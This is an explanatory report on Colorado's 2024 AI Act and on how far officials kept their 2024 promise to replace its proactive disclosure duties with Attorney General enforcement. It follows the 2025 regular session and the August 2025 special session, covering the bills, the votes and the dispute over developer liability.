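# The 2024 Promise to Replace Disclosure Duties in Colorado's AI Act with Attorney General Enforcement

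## What the 2024 law required and what the letter promised

Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 act) made Colorado the first US state to regulate broadly how businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about people. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024. On 13 June, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the bill, published a joint letter promising to revise it. Among other changes, they wanted to move from "a proactive disclosure regime" to investigation by the Attorney General after the fact. Judging whether they kept that promise requires care because the Attorney General already had the power to enforce the act and the signers committed more firmly to a direction than to a result.

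The act's duties were to begin on 1 February 2026. The legislature later moved that date to 30 June 2026 (DLA Piper, *Colorado*). It then replaced the act (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*) before the new date arrived, so no business ever had to carry out these duties.

### Whom the act covered

Most of the duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, which made consequential decisions or were a substantial factor in making them. A decision was consequential if it had a material effect on whether a Colorado resident got education, work, credit, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help, or on what terms. AI output was a "substantial factor" if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome.

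The legislature split responsibility between developers, who make or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, who use high-risk ones. When a bank buys software that scores loan applications, the software company is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the applicant is the consumer. The law aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact, on grounds such as race, age, disability or sex, that results from the use of an AI system. A business could be responsible for such discrimination even if it did not intend it.

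### Who had to tell what to whom

The act contained eight duties to volunteer information.

| Who | To whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Deployers and other developers | Foreseeable uses, known harmful uses, summaries of training data, limitations, discrimination risks, testing, and what a deployer needs for an impact assessment | On supplying the system |
| Developer | The public, on a website or in a public inventory | Types of high-risk system on offer and how the developer manages discrimination risks | Continuously, with an update within 90 days of a substantial modification |
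| Developer | The Attorney General and all known deployers and other developers | Known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination | Within 90 days of finding that the system has caused discrimination or probably has, or of a credible report from a deployer that it has |
| Deployer | The consumer | That a high-risk system is in use, its purpose, a plain-language description, contact details and any right to opt out of profiling | Before the decision |
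| Deployer | The consumer | The main reasons for an adverse decision, how the system contributed, and the type and source of the data | After the decision |
| Deployer | The public, on a website | Types of high-risk system in use, how the deployer manages the risks, and what information it collects | Continuously |
| Deployer | The Attorney General | That a system has caused algorithmic discrimination | Within 90 days of the discovery |
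| Developer or deployer | Anyone dealing with a consumer-facing AI system, high-risk or not | That they are dealing with an AI | At the interaction, unless it is obvious |

All eight count as proactive disclosure duties because the business had to act without any complaint or investigation, even when the duty followed an event. A lender, for example, had to explain every adverse decision in which a high-risk system played a substantial part, whether or not anyone suspected discrimination. The 90-day reports count too, although one could group them with enforcement because they would have supplied the Attorney General with cases. They required a company to report itself before anyone investigated, which is the arrangement the signers said they wanted to move away from.

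The Attorney General could also demand a developer's documentation or a deployer's risk policy and assessments without suspecting wrongdoing, and the business then had 90 days to produce them. This power resembles a disclosure duty, but it fits better with enforcement because the business hands over these records only on request.

Neither developers nor deployers had to reveal trade secrets, but a deployer that withheld information from a consumer on that ground had to say so and explain why. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could skip the website statement if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the developer intended, and made available to consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had given them. They still had to give consumers both notices and send the Attorney General the 90-day report.

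### The duties that were not disclosures

Developers and deployers alike had a duty of reasonable care: they had to guard consumers against any risk of algorithmic discrimination that they knew about or should have foreseen. The other duties of this kind fell on deployers:

- A deployer had to run a risk-management program, with named processes and staff for finding and reducing discrimination risks. The program had to be reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and of the deployer's size.
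- It had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system, repeat it every year and after any substantial modification, and keep the records for three years after it last used the system. Qualifying small deployers were free of this duty and of the risk-management program.
- It had to check once a year that each system was not causing discrimination.
- After an adverse decision it had to let the consumer correct wrong personal data and appeal, with review by a human being if that was technically feasible.

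These duties depended on the disclosures. Without the developer's documentation, a deployer could hardly assess a system it had bought. A business that met its documentation and notice duties also gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, so the Attorney General would have had to prove the opposite. If legislators removed the disclosures, they would also have to decide how a business could show that it had used reasonable care.

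### Who could enforce it

The Attorney General had "exclusive authority" to enforce the act from the start. The legislature expressly ruled out a private right of action, so individuals could not sue under the act themselves. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. *All Eyes on AI* (Friel, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024), a guide for businesses, puts the maximum civil penalty at $20,000 per violation, with each affected consumer or transaction counting separately, and at $50,000 if the consumer is elderly.

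The act did not give businesses a cure period, a set time to fix a violation before the Attorney General could sue. A business did have a defence if it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise followed a recognised risk-management framework.

The promised shift "to the traditional enforcement regime" therefore required no new enforcement power. Weiser could already have investigated a suspected violation and sued once the duties began. The promise was mainly to remove the advance duties and rely on investigation after the fact. Those investigations would have less information to work with, because consumers and the Attorney General would have learned where to look for violations from the notices and 90-day reports.

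### Why the letter came four weeks after the signing

Polis had doubts about the bill before he signed it, and his administration had urged Rodriguez to turn it into a task force (TSS Colorado, *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, 2024). His signing statement described "a complex compliance regime" with "narrow exceptions for small deployers" (Pluribus News, *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*). He asked the sponsors to "significantly improve" their approach before the act took effect (Seyfarth, *Colorado Governor Signs Broad AI Bill Regulating Employment Decisions*, 2024). He also thought Congress should handle the subject, and warned that a patchwork of state rules would deter competition (Denver7, *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law*).

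Beyond the paperwork, Polis objected to the law's treatment of intent. He wrote that laws against discrimination generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results "regardless of intent", and he encouraged legislators to re-examine that (Colorado Newsline, *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, 2024). The joint letter does not mention this objection, so its three signers made no joint promise about intent.

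Businesses objected to the bill's cost and breadth. A week before the signing, the Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade group, asked for a veto because of the bill's "extensive disclosure requirements", which it said would force companies to reveal business intelligence to competitors. It wanted the state to strengthen its existing civil rights laws instead. The Colorado Sun (2024), reporting on the signing, quoted a letter from the Colorado Technology Association, which complained that the definition of AI could describe all software and that consumers could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse". On 24 May, in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), sixteen organisations, including the American Financial Services Association, complained to Polis about a rushed process and the Attorney General's broad power to make rules. The bill had moved quickly,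 from introduction on 10 April to final passage on 8 May, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The Colorado Sun (2024) reported in June that an outcry from about 200 technology executives and venture capitalists finally moved the officials. One of them, the investor Dan Caruso, said that a grocery store using AI at the cash register could face new reporting requirements. The text of the act gives that example little support, because adding up groceries is not a consequential decision. The store would have owed at most a notice that customers were dealing with an AI, and not even that where it was obvious. The definition of "artificial intelligence system" was very wide, but most of the duties applied only to the narrower "high-risk" category. The complaint is stronger against the definition of "substantial factor", which included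 any AI-generated content or recommendation that someone used as a basis for a consequential decision. That definition could well have covered a small employer with an AI feature in its hiring software.

### What the signers committed themselves to

In the letter from the State of Colorado (2024), the three officials closely repeated the businesses' argument that an "overly broad definition of AI, coupled with proactive disclosure requirements" might cause local companies to lose jobs and capital. They then named the areas where they would "focus on improvements".

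They would refine the definition of AI systems "to the most high-risk systems", in line with federal measures and the laws of other states with large technology sectors. Most of the act already applied only to high-risk systems, so this must mean either narrowing that category or removing the few duties that applied to other systems. The letter doesn't include draft wording that would show which was meant.

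The letter's signers said they would aim regulation at the developers of high-risk systems rather than at "smaller companies" whose only AI is in software they buy from others. The act already spared some small deployers the heaviest paperwork. The signers wanted to go further, but they gave no size limit and did not say that small deployers would be exempt.

The signers next promised, in a single line, to shift from disclosure to enforcement. They did not list the duties they meant or mention risk-management programs or impact assessments. On a narrow reading, the promise covers only the eight disclosure duties and does not change a deployer's internal work. It could also be read more broadly to rule out compulsory assessments in advance, because it describes a "traditional" regime in which the Attorney General investigates "matters after the fact." The narrow reading is closer to the words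 and fairer to hold the signers to.

The fourth commitment was a large change presented as a clarification. The signers would be "making clear" that a consumer's right of appeal meant the ability to bring matters to the Attorney General for investigation. Consumers could also go to the Colorado Civil Rights Commission. The act, however, plainly gave a rejected applicant an appeal against the decision itself, with a human reviewer where feasible. A complaint to the Attorney General might lead to a lawsuit, but it would not get a rejected loan application reconsidered.

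The fifth item committed the signers only to "considering other measures" that would make Colorado welcoming to new technology, especially for early-stage companies. Later in the letter, they said they "remain open to delays in the implementation of this law" to align Colorado's rules with those of other states.

The letter gave away a good deal. Rodriguez had told a legislative hearing that the bill required only three things of companies, two of them disclosures: notices to consumers, risk assessments and an accountability report when something went wrong. He hailed the act's passage on 4 June in Manny for Colorado's release *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), then signed the letter nine days later. Weiser had shifted his position too, since his office had testified that the bill had too few guardrails. Matt Scherer of the Center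 for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun that the changes "would completely neuter the law". But the Consumer Technology Association, an industry body, wanted outright repeal, as Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law* reported.

### How strong the promise was

The letter's firmest promise is that state and legislative leaders "will engage in a process to revise the new law", starting that day, in the run-up to the 2025 session and well before February 2026. The signers could keep this promise simply by doing that work. The talks were to run alongside a task force that the legislature had already set up.

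The letter's promise about the outcome is weaker. The signers wrote that they "will focus on improvements" in the listed areas, but they never wrote that the law would change. They did state the revision's intended result, which was the point of the letter for businesses deciding whether to invest in Colorado. The letter can reasonably be read as committing each signer to a serious effort towards the listed changes, but not as guaranteeing a vote.

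None of the letter's signers could change the law alone, because only the legislature can amend a statute, and it was not due to meet again until January 2025. Polis could call a special session, bargain with legislators, and sign or veto what they passed. Weiser could make rules on the content of the notices and reports and choose which cases to bring, but he could not repeal a duty in the act. Rodriguez had the most direct means, since he could introduce a revision bill and, as majority leader, rally senators behind it, but he had only one of the Senate's 35 votes and none in the House. No House member signed the letter, including the bill's two sponsors there. Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, added his name afterwards, but a mayor has no part in passing state law.

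### The tests

Five questions follow from the letter's wording and from the act it was meant to change.

1. Did the legislature remove the proactive duties? The eight duties in the table are the measure. Shortening a notice or exempting more businesses from it counts as partial removal.
2. Did after-the-fact enforcement become the main instrument? The Attorney General's exclusive authority proves nothing here, because he had it in 2024. What counts is whether businesses mostly answer for harm once someone suspects it, or still have to satisfy a list of requirements beforehand.
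3. Did the legislature make the other changes, namely a narrower definition, a lighter load on small deployers and an appeal that runs to the Attorney General? The promise to consider further measures is too loose to fail.
4. Did this happen before the law took effect? The signers had kept the option of delay open, so a change made after a postponement can still be in time. A postponement without a change does not meet the test.
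5. What did each signer do towards it? An official who worked for the listed changes and lost the vote kept the promise of process. One who let the matter drop, or worked for something else, did not.

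## The 2025 regular session: a revision bill fails

The letter's signers had promised talks, and they held most of them in the legislature's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force. Rodriguez chaired it, and Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 act in the House, was vice chair. Its 26 members included technology lobbyists, consumer and labour advocates, and academics. They met six times between August 2024 and January 2025.

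### What the task force could not settle

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), published in February, sorted proposed changes by how close the members were to agreement, but did not recommend specific amendments. It found apparent consensus only on "a handful of relatively minor proposed changes", which it did not list. The members thought that with more time they could agree on the meaning of "consequential decision", the exemptions, the documentation developers give deployers and the timing of impact assessments.

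Members found it harder to agree on reports to the Attorney General, because some would accept changes to them only if they were satisfied with other parts of the law, including what companies had to tell consumers directly. The members firmly disagreed on the definition of "substantial factor", the duty of care, the small-business exemption, a cure period, the consumer's right of appeal and the Attorney General's power to make rules. The letter's signers had already announced a direction on three of these subjects (scope, small companies and appeals), but eight months later the task force was no closer to agreement on them. Rodriguez still assured members that legislators would eventually amend the law, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*.

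The technology industry treated the letter as a promise the signers should keep. On 20 December, Champoux (2024) presented *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* for the Colorado Technology Association and two allied groups, putting the signers' statement straight after the title slide. The accompanying draft, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and Colorado Chamber of Commerce, 2024), followed the letter closely. Companies would keep records of their compliance but hand them to the Attorney General only if he had reasonable cause to suspect a violation. Deployers would no longer have to report their own discrimination. Consumers could no longer appeal to the deployer but could take their concerns to the Attorney General, who would use them to choose investigations.

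The draft also went further than the letter. It would have trimmed the documentation that developers owed deployers, barred the Attorney General from adding requirements by rule, given businesses 90 days to cure a violation and delayed the act by a year. But even the industry was not asking legislators to remove all eight proactive disclosure duties. The draft left the consumer notice before a decision unchanged and kept a notice after an adverse decision, as well as the public statements.

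Thirteen labour, civil rights and consumer groups, including the ACLU of Colorado and Consumer Reports, defended those duties in their *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. They wanted to keep direct, proactive notice, impact assessments and an appeal to a human. They argued that people often do not know that a company has used an automated system to judge them, and that companies have reasons to hide it, since such decisions are unpopular and invite scrutiny under civil rights law. This bears directly on the promise of Attorney General enforcement, because people cannot complain to the Attorney General about a system they do not know about.

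The groups cited New York City's law on AI in hiring, which researchers found companies had almost totally ignored. They blamed weak enforcement and a narrow definition that let employers decide for themselves whether they had to disclose anything. The example supports their case for a broad definition better than their case for notices, because New York's law already required disclosure and employers did not comply. The coalition also wanted the 2024 act to go further, with fuller notices, a ban on discriminatory systems and a private right of action. It warned that if the industry reopened old compromises, labour and consumer groups would push for a stronger law.

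### Senate Bill 25-318 as introduced

Rodriguez and Titone introduced their revision bill on 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended. Rodriguez described it as far from finished, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado Senate introduces bill aimed at fixing 2024 artificial intelligence* (2025). The bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), would have changed the eight disclosure duties.

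| Duty in the 2024 act | Effect of the bill |
|---|---|
| Developer's documentation for deployers and other developers | Kept with small changes, but narrowed for some small, young developers; delayed to 1 January 2027 |
| Developer's public statement | Kept, except for the same small developers; delayed to 1 January 2027 |
| Developer's report of discrimination risks to the Attorney General, deployers and other developers | Removed |
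| Deployer's notice to the consumer before a decision | Kept and expanded; delayed to 1 May 2026 |
| Deployer's explanation of an adverse decision | Kept and expanded; delayed to 1 May 2026 |
| Deployer's public statement | Kept, with more deployers exempt; delayed to 1 January 2027 |
| Deployer's report of discrimination to the Attorney General | Removed |
| Notice that a consumer is dealing with an AI | Kept; delayed to 1 January 2027 |

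The bill would have substantially expanded the consumer notices. Before a decision, a deployer would have had to name the system and its developer, describe what the system measured about the person and how, and explain the role humans played. After an adverse decision, it would have had 30 days to give its reasons, including the categories and sources of data that had counted against the consumer. A deployer that could not make these disclosures accurately could not have used the system for the decision.

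The bill would have made a large exception for hiring. Until the end of March 2027, an employer of any size that used AI only to recruit outside candidates could have been exempt from all the deployer duties, including both notices. To qualify, it would have had to use the system as the developer intended, keep its own data out of the system's continued learning and pass on any comparable impact assessment from the developer. The exemption would then have narrowed in steps to smaller employers, until by April 2030 only those with fewer than fifteen staff qualified.

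The bill would have relieved other deployers of some internal work. Risk-management programs, impact assessments and the rights to correct data and appeal would have applied only where no human meaningfully reviewed the AI's output. The threshold for exempting small deployers from these duties and from the website statement would have risen from 50 employees to 500, then fallen to 250 and finally to 100. But the remaining assessments would have covered more subjects, including labour law and privacy.

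Several of these additions closely followed the coalition's proposed wording, while the repeal of both reports to the Attorney General came from the industry's list. Rodriguez and Titone had tried roughly the exchange that the task force described, in which the state would receive less information and consumers would receive more.

The bill would have departed significantly from the letter on enforcement, because it would have repealed the duty of reasonable care for developers and deployers. That duty was the act's most direct rule about discrimination, and without it the Attorney General would mostly have enforced requirements for notices, records and assessments. He could still have pursued unlawful discrimination under other laws that gave him the power.

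Under the bill, the attorney general would have kept his exclusive authority to enforce the act but could not have used it until 1 January 2027, so nobody could have enforced the consumer notices for their first eight months. He could also have demanded more of a company's records than before, and still would not have needed to suspect a violation. The bill contained no cure period, and it narrowed the existing defence for businesses that fixed their own violations. A business would have had to fix the violation within seven days of discovering it and show that it was inadvertent, involved no negligence and affected fewer than 1,000 consumers.

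Although the bill would have been in time, it would have gone only a small way towards removing the proactive duties, since it ended two and enlarged two. It would have failed the enforcement test, because businesses would still have had to meet a list of requirements in advance. It would have made only some of the letter's other changes. Small deployers would have had fewer duties, and the heaviest duties would have applied to fewer systems, but the broad definition of "substantial factor" would still have applied to the notices. The bill limited appeals to certain decisions based on wrong data or unlawful information, and these appeals would still have gone to the deployer rather than the Attorney General.

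### The hearing of 5 May

By the time the Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee met, Rodriguez was no longer asking it to pass that text. He distributed amendment L.017, a "strike below" amendment, which replaces the whole body of a bill. TSS Colorado's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* reported that he hinted at dropping every provision except a short delay, and The Colorado Sun gave the new date as 14 April 2026. L.017 probably contained only that delay. If so, it would have left all eight disclosure duties unchanged and only given the negotiators ten more weeks to work on the promised change.

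The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists nine witnesses, none of them in support. Five opposed the bill, four representing the Colorado Technology Association and one the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado Bankers Association asked for amendments. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labour federation, was neutral.

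The business witnesses thought the bill left too much unclear and in places made compliance harder. Ruthie Barko of TechNet objected to the seven-day limit for fixing violations and to the definition of "substantial factor", which TechNet's members wanted to limit to decisions made without human review. Jenifer Waller of the bankers' association said that banks would have to notify customers whenever they blocked a card payment for suspected fraud. The bill's text partly supported her concern, because it counted banking transactions as consequential decisions and exempted anti-fraud tools only if they were not a substantial factor in such a decision.

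Brittany Morris Saunders, the technology association's president, asked for a delay to the end of 2026. When Rodriguez asked her whether the bill was at least an improvement, she replied that if her board had thought so, it would have sought amendments rather than opposed the bill.

Forseth told the committee that "we gave industry 90% of what they wanted" and that it still was not enough. That figure seems high compared with what the industry asked for in its December draft. The bill would have given businesses an end to self-reporting, a definition of discrimination tied to existing law and most of the delay they had asked for. It left out the draft's 90-day cure period, its limits on the Attorney General's rules and requests for records, and its replacement of appeals with complaints to him. Forseth also argued, more convincingly, that workers and consumers were already subject to AI without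 knowing when or how companies used it.

In his written testimony, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) also criticized the introduced bill, calling it "inadequate" to deal with the 2024 act's problems. He recommended a delay if legislators could not substantially fix it before the session ended.

When Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, realised that Rodriguez would not offer his own short delay, he proposed amendment L.014, which would have delayed the act's requirements until 1 January 2027. It failed 3 to 4, with the committee's Republicans in favour and its Democrats, including Rodriguez, against. The committee never voted on L.017. A minute later Rodriguez moved to postpone his own bill indefinitely, and the committee agreed 5 to 2. Baisley and Rod Pelton voted no, while Larry Liston, the third Republican, voted yes with the Democrats.

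Rodriguez said he had realised a couple of weeks earlier that the bill was not reaching a consensus, and that "both sides were not happy" with it. He also complained that an industry "that's never been regulated" had fought a measure meant to build trust through transparency. He was defending disclosure, although he had signed a letter promising to move away from it. He said he would keep negotiating, so killing the bill did not mean abandoning the promised process.

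### The second letter and the midnight deadline

The decision appeared to surprise Polis. Late that afternoon he and Weiser sent legislators a letter asking them to "take action now" and delay the act until January 2027. Denver Mayor Johnston, US Senator Michael Bennet, and US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen also signed it. Rodriguez, who had voted against a delay to the same date a few hours earlier, did not sign.

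The three officials who had promised the revision together now disagreed on how to proceed. Polis and Weiser wanted time for what they called "a balanced, future-ready framework", though a delay alone would have left all the disclosure duties in place.

Reviving SB 25-318 was no longer practical, because it needed two votes in the Senate that Monday. Late on Tuesday 6 May, supporters of a delay turned to another bill, Senate Bill 25-322, about the Attorney General's handling of discovery requests in lawsuits. Colorado Politics (2025) explained that the bill's original title had mentioned both consumer protection claims and the Attorney General, two subjects it shared with the 2024 act. The Senate had since narrowed the title to discovery requests, so Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, moved to change the title as well. His proposal, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor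 Amendment* (2025), would postpone the 2024 act's dates to 1 January 2027.

Lindstedt began at about 10:30 p.m. The House had to give the bill preliminary approval by midnight to hold the final vote on Wednesday, the last day of the session. He argued that schools and businesses needed more time "so people don't lose their jobs". Titone answered that companies had already had plenty of time to prepare and would use any more to try to repeal the law. She wanted to keep the February date because it would force everyone to negotiate over the summer.

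She then talked for most of an hour and offered several amendments, according to TSS Colorado's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025). House leaders eventually forced a vote, which Lindstedt won. But the House still had to adopt a report of what it had approved, and members could propose changes to it. Representative Yara Zokaie, another Democrat, moved to record the bill as lost. Titone was still discussing a further amendment at midnight, when SB 25-322 died along with the delay it contained.

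The 2024 act kept its start date of 1 February 2026. The next regular session would open on 14 January, so legislators would have 18 days to revise the act before its duties began, unless Polis called them back sooner.

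## The August 2025 special session: four bills and a delay

On 6 August 2025, Polis signed Executive Order D 2025 009, which called legislators to Denver for a special session on 21 August, mainly to address a budget shortfall. A federal tax law signed in July had cut the state's revenue, and his budget office projected a $783 million deficit. He also put the 2024 AI act on the agenda.

### Why the AI law was on a budget agenda

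In Colorado, legislators in a special session can consider only the subjects the governor names. Polis presented the act as one more cost the state could not afford. In his order calling the session, reproduced in the Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025), he estimated that state agencies would need nearly $5 million a year to comply with the act.

That estimate was uncertain. In 2024 the legislature's nonpartisan analysts budgeted nothing for state agencies, because the act did not clearly apply to any computer system the state was using. Software companies had since built generative AI into ordinary products, and agencies disagreed about which of their systems the act covered. Part of the cost therefore came from the broad definitions that the letter's signers had promised to narrow.

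Polis also cited the letter, writing that he had been pleased to work on it with "the sponsor and the Attorney General" but that "these changes haven't happened yet and time is running short". He asked legislators to make the act simpler and cheaper, and to consider postponing it. He did not ask them to replace disclosure with enforcement, although the subject he set, the act's "fiscal and implementation impacts", allowed it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Gov. Polis Orders Legislature Back to Change AI Law* (2025) quoted him as wanting the matter "settled sooner rather than later".

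Rodriguez thought a special session was the wrong place to settle the dispute over the AI Act. He told Denver7 reporter Bordelon that he would listen to anything if the industry really wanted to work on policy and consumers kept strong protections, but he doubted that a month was long enough. He would rather have negotiated all summer and introduced a bill in January.

### The four bills as introduced

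| Bill and main sponsors | Disclosure duties | Enforcement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB25B-1008 (Lindstedt, Carter) | Only notices that a consumer is dealing with an AI | Attorney General alone under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act; discrimination complaints to the state's civil rights division | 1 January 2027 |
| SB25B-004 (Rodriguez, Titone, Bacon) | Developers inform deployers; deployers inform people before and after decisions; notice of generative AI | Violations count as deceptive trade practices; no private right of action; developers share liability with deployers | 1 February 2026 |
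| HB25B-1009 (Weinberg) | The 2024 duties, but mostly for employment and public safety decisions only | As in the 2024 act | 1 August 2027 |
| SB25B-008 (Baisley) | None | Existing consumer and discrimination laws | 1 January 2026 |

Of the four bills, HB25B-1008 came closest to the promise in the letter. The version the Colorado General Assembly printed would have repealed seven of the eight disclosure duties and narrowed the last, the notice that a consumer is dealing with an AI. A deployer would have had to give that notice in advance only if the AI communicated with people to provide or deny something important, such as a job, a loan or housing. Any other chatbot that could pass for a human would have had to identify itself only when asked. A landlord whose chatbot turned away tenants would have had to tell them it was an AI, but a landlord who used software to score applications in the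 background would not have had to tell them anything. The consumer and labour coalition was worried about the background scoring, because tenants would have had no reason to complain.

The bill's enforcement provisions also followed the letter. Only the Attorney General could have enforced the bill, and a court could have ordered a business to stop, give up its gains and compensate the people it had harmed. Someone who suspected discrimination could have filed a complaint against the system's developer with the civil rights division. The letter's signers had offered roughly these two routes in place of an appeal to the deployer. The bill also took its definition of AI from federal law.

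A House committee approved HB25B-1008 8 to 5 on the first day. The committee added a clause to protect consumers' existing right to sue under the Consumer Protection Act, according to the Colorado House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2025), so enforcement would not have rested entirely with the Attorney General. In Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of ‘non-human’ nature*, Andrew Wood of TechNet called the bill "a big step in the right direction". Jon Nordmark, co-founder of the software company Iterate.ai, complained that the 2024 act made small developers produce large volumes of documentation. The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora wrote to legislators to warn against letting the act take effect as it stood.

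Rodriguez's SB25B-004 still relied mainly on disclosure. Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025), a cost estimate by the legislature's analysts, describes replacements for four of the eight duties. Developers would have had to provide an analysis of whether their system might break consumer protection or discrimination law, and disclose the steps they had taken to prevent that, the system's intended uses and its possible misuses. Deployers would have had to pass this on to the people affected, before and after a decision, along with a list of 20 personal characteristics that had influenced the system. People could also have seen and corrected their data.

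The analysts' summary of the bill mentions no public statements, reports of discrimination to the Attorney General, risk-management programs or impact assessments, so Rodriguez had given up much of the 2024 act. Bloomberg Law's *Businesses Face Softer AI Rules in Potential Colorado Compromise* (2025) reported that developers would no longer have to assess their systems proactively. That overstates the relief, since developers could hardly have supplied the analysis the bill required without some assessment. The bill also covered more technology than the 2024 act, although the letter's signers had promised a narrower scope. It included any computation that used data analytics to produce a simplified output to help a human decide.

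The broad definition made the bill expensive for the state. The analysts expected it to cost at least $4.4 million in the first year and $7.1 million in the next, counting only the state's information technology office and the courts. The office thought the bill would affect at least 19 state systems. The probation service uses software to give people a risk score. In that service alone, about 71,000 people a year would have been entitled to the disclosures, and the analysts assumed a tenth of them would challenge the result. Polis had called the session to save money, but this bill would have cost two departments more than he said the existing act would cost all of them. By contrast, Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008 Fiscal Note* (2025) predicted savings of about $35,000 in the first year and $67,000 in the next.

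The other two bills failed on the first day. HB25B-1009 would have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue, and local governments with fewer than 100,000 residents, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). It would have fulfilled much of what the letter promised on scope and small companies, but the remaining businesses would have kept the same disclosure duties. A House committee voted 8 to 4 to postpone it indefinitely.

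SB25B-008 would have repealed the 2024 requirements, including every disclosure duty, and affirmed that existing protections applied whatever technology a business used. It offered little new enforcement in exchange. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025) records that a motion to advance the bill failed by 2 to 3 and that the committee then postponed it indefinitely. Baisley tried again on Sunday with a similar amendment to SB25B-004, which failed by 13 to 22. The Senate's journal lists Rodriguez among the 13 in favor, which is odd because he was the author of the 2024 act, and is perhaps a mistake.

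### The Sunday compromise

The session became a contest between the two remaining bills. Unions and consumer groups supported Rodriguez's rewrite, while the technology industry and schools backed HB25B-1008. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill, according to an Axios Denver count cited in Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*.

SB25B-004 passed its first committee 4 to 3, with all three Republicans opposed. At that hearing, Rodriguez and his colleagues addressed some of the complaints businesses had made in May by exempting routine card and bank transactions, banks' anti-fraud tools, and developers who shared all the components of their systems freely.

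The bill then stalled until Sunday 24 August, when Rodriguez changed the membership of the Senate Appropriations Committee to get it through. He enlarged the Democratic majority from 4–3 to 5–2 and replaced Senator Jeff Bridges, a Democrat who seemed to oppose the bill. The Colorado Sun called such a mid-session change highly unusual. The committee still passed the bill by only 4–3, because Senator Judy Amabile, a Democrat and a sponsor of HB25B-1008, voted no. She feared that legislators were rushing into unintended consequences.

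Rodriguez made two large concessions that day. He moved the start date from February to May 2026, although he had previously opposed any delay because he feared it would only prolong the talks. He also dropped the list of 20 characteristics. Instead, the deployer would tell people after a decision how to use their rights, and people would have 90 days to ask which of their characteristics had most influenced the system and where the data came from. This was a real step towards the letter, because businesses would have had to give the detailed explanation only on request, but they would still have had to give notices before and after a decision.

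By Sunday night, leading Democrats were telling colleagues they had the framework of a deal with consumer advocates, unions, schools and part of the technology industry. They did not publish its terms, and Rodriguez insisted there was "no deal yet". Representatives of the largest technology companies complained that the negotiators had shut them out.

### The dispute over shared liability

The deal broke down mainly over how liable developers should be for discrimination by their customers. As introduced, SB25B-004 already made both developers and deployers liable when a deployer's use of a system led to a violation of the law. But it had a safe harbour for developers who, for example, had taken all reasonable steps to prevent misuse.

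Late on Sunday, Rodriguez replaced that clause with joint and several liability, which lets an injured party collect the full amount from either the developer or the deployer. The one who pays can then recover a share from the other. The rule would have applied if the deployer had used the system for its intended or advertised purpose, in a way the developer intended or could reasonably have expected, and had not materially altered the output with data reflecting its own judgment. A judge or jury would have assigned each a percentage of the fault.

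If an employer used a hiring tool as advertised and the tool led it to unlawfully reject applicants because of their age, Rodriguez's amendment would have made the tool's developer share liability. The employer may have had no way to detect the flaw, so this fits the letter's aim of regulating developers rather than the small companies that buy from them. But the amendment covered any "violation of law" that the system had facilitated, so it could have applied well beyond cases brought by the Attorney General.

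The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that technology leaders warned the new clause would drive AI development out of Colorado, since no other state had such a rule. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce said the clause would raise legal risks for all businesses. Jonathan Singer of the Boulder Chamber said companies were pausing expansions and considering moves out of state, but his examples concerned the 2024 act as it stood, so they are weak evidence about the new clause.

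Rodriguez withdrew the amendment before the Senate finished work that night, and all 35 senators voted to record it as lost. This restored the original clause, with its safe harbour, to the text awaiting a final vote on Monday, but the deal still failed. "Overnight, the tech industry decided that they were so unhappy", he told the Senate, according to Wilson (2025) in *Colorado Special Session Sends First Set of Bills to Governor*. He said business, consumer advocates, labour and educators had come together, but "big tech" had refused because of the liability.

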